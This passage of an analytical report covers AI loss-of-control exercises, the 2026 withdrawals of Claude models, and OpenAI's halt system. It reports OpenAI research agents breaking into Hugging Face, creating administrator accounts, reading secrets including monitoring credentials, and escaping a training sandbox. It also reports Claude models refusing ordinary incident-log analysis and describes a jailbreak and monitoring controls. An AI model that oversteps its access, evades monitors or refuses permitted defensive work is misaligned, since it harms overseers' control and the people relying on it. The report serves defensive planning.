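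Participants also wanted investigators to establish whether an incident was an attack or a malfunction. A misaligned model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because there may be no attacker and every component may be working as its engineers intended. A team looking for an intruder or a bug could find neither and wrongly conclude that the model is safe to restart.

### Crisis games about losing control of AI

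Some exercises deal with the most extreme form of misalignment. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

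Somani and colleagues want AI developers to set clear procedures for escalating incidents and to practise them regularly. This would help an operator whose supplier notices a fault first. The operator would still need its own exercises, since a developer can't rehearse a utility's return to manual control.

RAND has also run a crisis game called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Starting in spring 2025, four groups each played it for two hours. The players acted as senior officials advising the US president after a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Halfway through, the scenario jumped forward a week, and the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

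In all four groups, players doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale. They wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest systems and a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, in case the attack had compromised the software. All the groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure. Players also worried about the harm their own emergency measures would do to society, and asked for estimates of it.

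These doubts are useful, but they come mostly from people who don't run infrastructure. RAND counted 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts among the 50 players. An engineer from a water company might have known which pumps could run without their computers. The scenario also skipped a week, when most of the work of keeping water and power flowing would have taken place.

The players struggled most to decide who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to contain it. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. An operator with a suspect AI can do the same on a smaller scale. The operator may not know for days whether the system is misaligned or compromised, and so whether a clean copy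 would be safe to reinstall. In the meantime, it is right in either case to cancel the AI's accounts and move to the fallback.

RAND designed the scenario to emphasise loss of control, so the game is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may have extra capabilities, such as better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show which preparations change the players' decisions, though not whether the preparations would work.

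The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran a similar simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Participants played US agencies such as the CIA and foreign powers including China. IST's account omits the exercise's length and the number of participants.

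One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. His doubt may be justified for a government facing every possible AI crisis, but a bank or utility can list the AI systems it uses and write a removal plan for each important one.

Research on AI loss of control has a similar gap. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that this work deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention, and sets out a framework for responding to catastrophic incidents. The framework separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A utility that can still switch off its AI is in a much better position than in either case, and it can practise the response at a reasonable cost.

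### Has any exercise replaced an operator's AI?

GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, would be an obvious place to rehearse an AI shutdown. NERC's information-sharing centre runs it every two years. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, and that a tabletop exercise followed on 20 November. The organisations practised their own emergency plans at the same time. A utility could easily include an instruction to stop using its forecasting AI in its part of the exercise.

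RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the exercise scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. NERC released its lessons in March 2026, with recommendations on cyber and physical security, according to the American Public Power Association. These public summaries don't mention removing an AI, though an exercise of this size could have included that without it appearing in them.

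Organisers could adapt the scenario of ANSSI's REMPAR25 exercise to an AI incident with few changes. Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet domain and took part, explains that in the scenario attackers had secretly altered an application used by many French organisations so that, on a chosen day, it would start shutting down other programs or extracting data. Afnic compares this with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security program with extensive permissions crashed computers around the world. A compromised AI agent with similar permissions could do as much damage, and many organisations might have to remove it on the same day.

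RAND has also held tabletop exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes their subject as crises caused by AI-enabled cyberattacks. In these exercises, as in the Bank of England's operational stress tests, AI is mainly a tool used by an attacker.

No published material on the CISA, ANSSI, IST and RAND exercises, and no summary of GridEx VIII, describes an operator switching off its own AI and putting a replacement into service. Companies may have rehearsed this privately. The EU's Cyber Europe exercises, which this comparison does not cover, could also include an example.

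A laboratory may be the best place to start. Idaho National Laboratory has a programme to find and reduce the risks of using AI to manage power grids. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, calls it the first of its kind. Researchers who are already testing how such an AI fails could also measure how long operators take to get the grid running without it.

### What a discussion can find out

Tabletop exercises need few resources. CISA's first one took about 200 hours of participants' time, or five working weeks for one person, not counting travel and preparation. RAND's format needs no preparation by the players, so RAND can repeat the same game with different groups. ANSSI has published its scenario and instructions in English for any organisation to use.

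Tabletop exercises are also good for finding out who has authority and who needs to know. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the first exercise helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's organisations. He told CyberScoop that part of the task was to agree on terms with AI companies that were new to this work. These results are modest, but they are easier to achieve in an exercise than during an emergency.

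The network operator in the earlier example, with its misbehaving load-balancing AI, might expect to regain trusted control in 8 hours and 46 minutes, including 45 minutes to decide on the halt. In a tabletop exercise, the control room manager and the head of security discover that each is waiting for the other's approval. They agree that either can order the halt, which cuts the decision to 15 minutes and the total to 8 hours and 16 minutes.

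The exercise is useful for an afternoon's work, but if the manual controls need repairs and take ten hours to start instead of two, the real total is 16 hours and 16 minutes, about twice what the participants would believe. The tabletop exercise before the 2018 Plum Island drill left a similar gap between giving an order and carrying it out.

The problem therefore lies mostly with organisations that stop after the discussion. A facilitator can list every action that participants assume will work, such as "we'd go back to the old software", and assign somebody to test each one. The operator in this example would have found the faulty manual controls by trying to start them, without a full drill.

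### The AI exercises against the five questions

As far as the published accounts show, none of these exercises stopped a real AI system or had a substitute carry real load, which is normal for tabletop exercises.

The organisers kept the scenarios fairly surprising. ANSSI told its facilitators not to show the scenario to the players, and CISA's late arrivals had to join the incident partway through. But people who accept an invitation to an AI exercise already know that an AI will probably cause trouble. In a real incident, staff might spend the first few hours suspecting a faulty sensor or a colleague's mistake before considering the AI.

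The players mostly had to imagine losing their tools. Players in one of RAND's groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a secure alternative. But the players themselves could still talk to each other across the table. To make the loss real, an organiser could put them in separate rooms and ban any phone or messaging system that the AI could have reached.

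None of the organisers published criteria for passing. CISA wanted to explore and assess, RAND wanted to collect ideas, and ANSSI wanted two groups of experts to understand each other better, so it was almost impossible to fail these exercises. An operator could set a stricter test in the same meeting room by giving participants 30 minutes to identify who can order the halt, reach that person without using the AI's network, and get a decision.

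## Two forced removals of Claude from service in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice forced organisations to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude altogether, and the Pentagon took about seven months to finish removing it. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer within hours of receiving a government letter. In both cases users had to manage without a model, whereas participants in the published AI exercises only had to discuss doing so.

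### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend software against attack. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

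On Thursday night, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The timeline below combines Axios' reporting with Anthropic's statements.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
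|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon reports the jailbreak to officials |
| Friday 12 June, 1pm | Government demands a takedown within 90 minutes (an Anthropic source's account) |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| Friday 12 June, about 10pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| Friday 26 June | Government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
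| Tuesday 30 June | Government lifts the controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The Anthropic source said that the government called at 1pm, cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. Both could be partly true, since officials may have raised the problem in the morning and set a deadline only in the afternoon. If so, Anthropic had most of a day to prepare. If the 1pm call was the first warning, it had about nine hours. In either case, the 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30pm with both models still running, and Anthropic took them down only after it received a legal order almost three hours later.

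Access ended about four and a half hours after the letter. Anthropic's executives spent part of that day arguing with officials, and the published accounts don't separate the arguing from the technical work, so the switch-off itself may have taken only minutes.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. American users could legally have continued, but the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

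The June withdrawal affected all users because Anthropic could not apply the restriction only to the users it covered. The officials in RAND's crisis game had wanted to be able to switch off only the riskiest systems, and the withdrawal shows what happens when nobody has built a selective option beforehand. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality.

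### Was there a reason to halt the model?

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

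Officials blamed Anthropic for not taking the warning seriously. One source familiar with their thinking said the government would never have stepped in if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a more general argument for intervention. Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, so Fable 5 might also be dangerous if people could easily get around its safeguards. This argument is fair in principle, but it depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests it unlocked little.

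The two sides had not agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model was taken out of service. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. It is drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such a standard would serve the same purpose as the thresholds that CISA wants operators to set for switching to non-AI systems, though it covers misuse by people, not misbehavior by the model itself.

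### The return of a slightly different model

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. Fable 5 came back first on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there, so buying the model through another cloud company had not protected them from losing it.

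The restored service also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses, to block the reported jailbreak. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer whose software had worked on 11 June could have found on 1 July that some of the same requests went to a weaker model. Operators should therefore retest a supplier's model when they take it back after a halt, even if the supplier calls it the same model.

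### What customers fell back on

The easiest fallback was another Claude model, because Anthropic kept all its others running. Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice. It was less capable, scoring 45.7% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam against 53.3% for Fable 5, but it cost half as much, according to PureSource News. Anthropic's documentation for the new models included a guide to refusals and fallbacks, which InfoQ (2026) recommended to developers. Developers who had followed the guide may already have built a switch to another model into their software.

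There is little public evidence of what customers did. The clearest complaint came from security professionals. By the Sunday evening, more than 40 of them, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, had signed an open letter arguing that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). They were protesting about lost capability and market uncertainty rather than reporting a service failure. Anthropic was badly affected because many of its foreign-born staff need its models for their work.

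Neither Anthropic's statements nor Axios' coverage mentions a bank, utility or hospital that lost a service. This is only weak evidence that none did, since a company that spent the weekend switching models would have had little reason to announce it. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but this figure is a better indication of how many could use the model than of how many depended on it.

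Few organisations could have depended much on Fable 5 after three days. Those that had used Opus 4.8 on the Monday still had their old instructions, test results and staff habits on the Friday night. Many subscribers were also still getting Fable 5 at no extra cost, in an introductory period due to end on 22 June. A bank or utility that followed CISA's advice to test a new AI system outside live operations first would hardly have begun testing.

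The withdrawal therefore tested how fast a developer can take a model away, but hardly tested how well customers manage without one. Losing Opus 4.8 would have been much harder for customers. If the government had suspended all of Anthropic's models, customers would also have lost the obvious fallback and had to find another supplier over a weekend. By October, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) was advising organisations to plan for a model shutdown, partly because of proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

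### The order to remove Claude from federal systems

Claude was much more deeply embedded in the US government. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and the Pentagon had run Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. It was the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). It also ran inside Maven, a system from the software company Palantir the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets.

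The dispute was over whether the contract would let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which it did not believe the model was safe for. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. At 3:47pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon.

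Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The label excludes a company from supplying sensitive national security systems, and Congress created it with foreign saboteurs in mind. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

Several civilian agencies went through something closer to an emergency halt than the Pentagon's phase-out, which drew most of the attention. The General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on a shared government AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury removed the models within a week. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall, which is probably the quickest way for an organisation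 to halt a supplier's model without the supplier's help.

Some of these agencies seem to have halted Claude before finding out what relied on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March, three days after Trump's order, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". UK banks have to map such dependencies in advance. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Pausing works as a fallback for research but would not work for a payment system or a power grid.

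### What the ban covered

Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. But government lawyers said in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. The designation also would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid this by other means.

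Many companies reacted before hearing any of this. Within days, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with questions and doubts. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a compliance crisis, with no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. An operator that halts an AI should expect suppliers to ask about such products too, and should decide early whether the order covers the model's past output or only its future use.

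Some government agencies still used Anthropic's models. According to news reports cited by the court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using an earlier Mythos model in April.

### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one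 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

Neither court required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But the uncertainty made Claude harder to remove. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some military users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over.

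The courts also discussed who could switch Claude off. In the Washington ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. But in the California case, nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that once it supplies a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it.

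Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled access to the model. At the Pentagon, Claude kept running without Anthropic's involvement, so the department and its contractors had to find and remove it themselves. An operator that runs a model on its own systems is protected against a sudden withdrawal like the one in June, but it can't rely on the developer to stop the model in an emergency.

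### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

People who knew the systems expected replacing Claude to be slow. In February, people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into models, rethink how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that replacement models worked as the military expected. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran.

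Reuters reported that week, in a story carried by The Star as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), that Palantir would have to put another model into Maven and rebuild parts of its software. Developers were frustrated because changing models meant losing the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. According to Particle News's summary of the report, certifying replacements for classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months for some systems.

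One account of a manual fallback is fairly clear. According to Parameter, another summary of the Reuters report, some complex dataset searches that Claude had handled were done manually again in programs such as Microsoft Excel. This can keep a small team going for a while, but nobody has published how much slower it was or how many errors it caused.

Finding a substitute model was much easier than fitting it into existing systems. The Pentagon invited four AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, to deploy their models, according to MeriTalk. By June it was testing models from those three as replacements across classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. TechNews 科技新報's *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) says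 that date was earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, although the 180 days set in March also ended then.

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that he thought relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

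On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the 180 days ended, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, while *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says nobody has explained it. It is also unclear when Maven changed over. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a Spanish reprint of the BBC story, presents the move as recent, which does not fit well with Michael's account.

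Seven months is much less than the 18 that some users had feared. Those users may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have hurried approvals or gone without some functions. Without a published comparison of the work before and after, outsiders can't tell which.

Opinions of the replacements differ too. In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The models had improved in the meantime, but Michael was also defending a decision he had helped make. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's AI platform, which doesn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email,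 so the comparison isn't good evidence about the removal.

The replacement can also introduce risks that nobody notices at first. Kahn, a researcher who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, warned in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that experienced users would keep checking for the mistakes they had learned to expect from Claude, while the new model made different ones. According to the article, users with the most customised workflows are likely to be the most exposed. They are also the people an organisation would normally ask to test the new model, so it may need testers who never learned Claude's typical mistakes.

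### Comparing the removals

The civilian agencies deserve their own column, because they faced the same order as the Pentagon without its phase-out.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Civilian agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hours at most | None | 180 days |
| Time until use stopped | About 4½ hours after the letter | From hours to about a week | About seven months |
| Substitute | Older Claude models, already running | Some agencies still had to find one | Rival models, after testing and approval |
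| Depth of integration | Three days of use | Varied, and partly unknown | Classified networks, Maven and custom agents |
| Could users go back? | Yes, after 18 days | Yes, after the March injunction | Not while the Pentagon's ban stands |

The speed of each removal depended mostly on how deeply users had built the model into their work. Fable 5 went offline within hours with little reported damage because nobody had yet built much around it. At the Pentagon, officials chose a gradual phase-out because a fast halt might have disrupted military operations. It resembled the orderly exits that EU banks have to plan for under DORA, in that the old model kept working until the new one was ready.

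Both removals tested readiness in ways that drills usually fail to. The real system stopped, and at the Pentagon the substitutes had to do real work. Fable 5's users and the civilian agencies had almost no warning. But users kept most of their other tools, including their accounts, records and messaging systems, and Fable 5's users could still turn to Anthropic for help and for another model.

The Pentagon had a measurable target, to remove Claude within 180 days, and missed it. But the target measured only whether units had stopped using Claude. A unit could meet it by going back to spreadsheets, even if its analysts then took ten times as long. A UK bank's time limit has the same weakness if it sets no minimum volume.

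### What would change if the model were misaligned

Neither removal followed a finding that Claude was pursuing its own aims in the service it was removed from. In June, the government was worried about people misusing the model. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might sabotage Claude or hide biases in it, but Judge Lin found no factual basis for believing this. The government also conceded in her court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

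As a result, nobody had to detect a problem by watching the model at work. Amazon found the jailbreak by looking for one, and the dispute with the Pentagon took place in emails, meetings and the press. An operator with a misaligned model might spend weeks noticing small oddities in its behavior before anyone suggested switching it off.

Nobody had to doubt Claude's past work either. Palantir built parts of Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Parameter. If the Pentagon had believed that Claude was misaligned, then besides replacing the model, engineers would have had to check the code it had written and analysts would have had to review the intelligence it had sorted. The workflows that staff were still building with Claude in March would have been suspect too. Any of these checks could take longer than installing a new model.

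Falling back to Opus 4.8 in June would also have been much less safe, because it came from the same developer and might have shared the flaw. The civilian agencies' experience is more relevant here, since they lost all of Anthropic's models at once.

Staff resistance would also be more dangerous if the model were misaligned. Military users delayed because they liked Claude and thought the order was stupid, as one contractor put it. That order came out of a dispute over contract terms, so a few extra weeks of use did little harm. A misaligned model would have more time to act with each delay, and the staff who trusted it most would probably be the last to believe the warning. The government's June letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of its security concern. An operator that explained a halt this poorly could expect its staff to look for ways around it.

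If Claude had been misaligned, the Pentagon could not have left it in place for seven months while preparing a substitute. Eighteen days after Trump's order, Stanley expected to need more than another month just to begin the transition. If the Pentagon had halted Claude on the first day, the users he was describing would have spent at least seven weeks of a war relying on whatever fallback they had.

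## Stopping a model on command: OpenAI's halt system and the proposed shutdown laws

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop models that were acting against its wishes, which was not the case in either removal of Claude. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, and some members of Congress want every large AI developer to be able to stop its models on command. Both efforts focus on the halt, which is usually the shortest step in a removal.

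### The response to the July 2026 incident

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The intrusion took place from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected the activity and stopped it on their own systems, as OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

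By then OpenAI had already had two warnings from its own research systems. The timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt version of the service starts up |
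| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its models to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
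| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family and shut it down |

OpenAI staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July, but 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The problem was detected in June, but staff wrongly let the tests continue. The mistake is understandable because a model in a hacking test is supposed to do alarming things. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

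In early July, OpenAI carried out a small-scale shutdown that failed at the restoration step. It took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but the rebuilt service had others, and agents had reached the public internet by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. A utility or bank under pressure to restore service could easily bring back a system with undiscovered faults too.

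Later in July, responders spent much of their effort taking away what the models had acquired. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, disabled 311 storage areas where agents had exchanged messages, and shut down six sets of programs the models had started. OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised machines, database and storage, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from that research environment. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

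Between the alert and the halt on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so the delay may have given the agents a way to interfere with the alarm. A bank or utility in the same position would have to replace every exposed secret before it could trust its monitoring again.

Finding every copy of the model took longer still. Staff found the last known copy six days after reporting that the whole model family was off, even though all the copies were inside one company. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the intrusion.

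Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack logs with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and an earlier Opus, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An operator that plans to use AI in an emergency should therefore test it on realistic logs during a drill.

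### Two pauses and a shutdown that failed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first slowed its own research by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company also expanded its monitoring and estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

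The August policy set two useful time targets. The monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are now expected to pause the activity even if they are still unsure, which deals well with the problem of June.

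On 20 September, an agent in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The August policy gave staff about a fifth of that time to rule out a false alarm.

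OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's safety measures, engineers used the pause to find the cause and add blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a new training run with further alignment work. This is sensible, since repairing the environment would not change the model's behaviour.

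September's failure was a harder test than most planned exercises because nobody had arranged it, a real system had to stop, and the August policy had set a rough standard, which the response did not meet. But no substitute had to take over, because OpenAI's research could wait until October, which would not be possible for a power grid or a payment system.

### What the 35 seconds covers

In November OpenAI described a central halt system in its *Control Room*. When the monitoring software or a person triggers a halt to a research job, Control Room marks it as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check the job's permission and reject the request.

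The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from permissions that those computers store temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The check takes place where the model runs, so the halt doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function into a program.

The 35 seconds starts with the decision to intervene. Under the August targets, up to an hour could pass before that, with 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for staff to check it. If the full hour passed, the halt would account for about 1% of the total time. In July and September, hours or weeks passed before anyone stopped the model.

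OpenAI also wants to shorten the decision. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. This could remove most of the hour. A false alarm would interrupt some research at OpenAI, but at a utility it could leave the network without its load-balancing AI at a critical moment.

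The 35-second figure also applies only to research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public services have a more centralised design and separate procedures for taking a model down. A bank that uses an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that OpenAI would stop the model within 35 seconds.

Stopping a model's output doesn't cancel its accounts or undo its actions, and OpenAI spent much of 20 July cleaning up after its models.

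Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs lose access to their models until it recovers. This is a good choice for research, but a utility that copied it would lose its AI whenever the halt system had a fault. An attacker who wanted a blackout might then attack the halt system instead of the AI. The utility could accept this design only if its fallback could start without notice.

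### Testing the containment every day

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safety measures from training to public release. Frontier training now takes place without internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the research environment by trying to break out of it. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts the security team and stops the work.

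Continual testing has a clear advantage over an annual drill because staff can't prepare for a particular date, and engineers may discover within days that a change has weakened the protection. The result is also easy to judge, since a model either gets out or doesn't. A bank or utility could do the same by having a program check every night that its AI can't reach the backup data or the fallback system.

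But these tests check whether the barriers hold, not whether staff would be willing to stop a valuable model on incomplete evidence or whether a customer could work without it.

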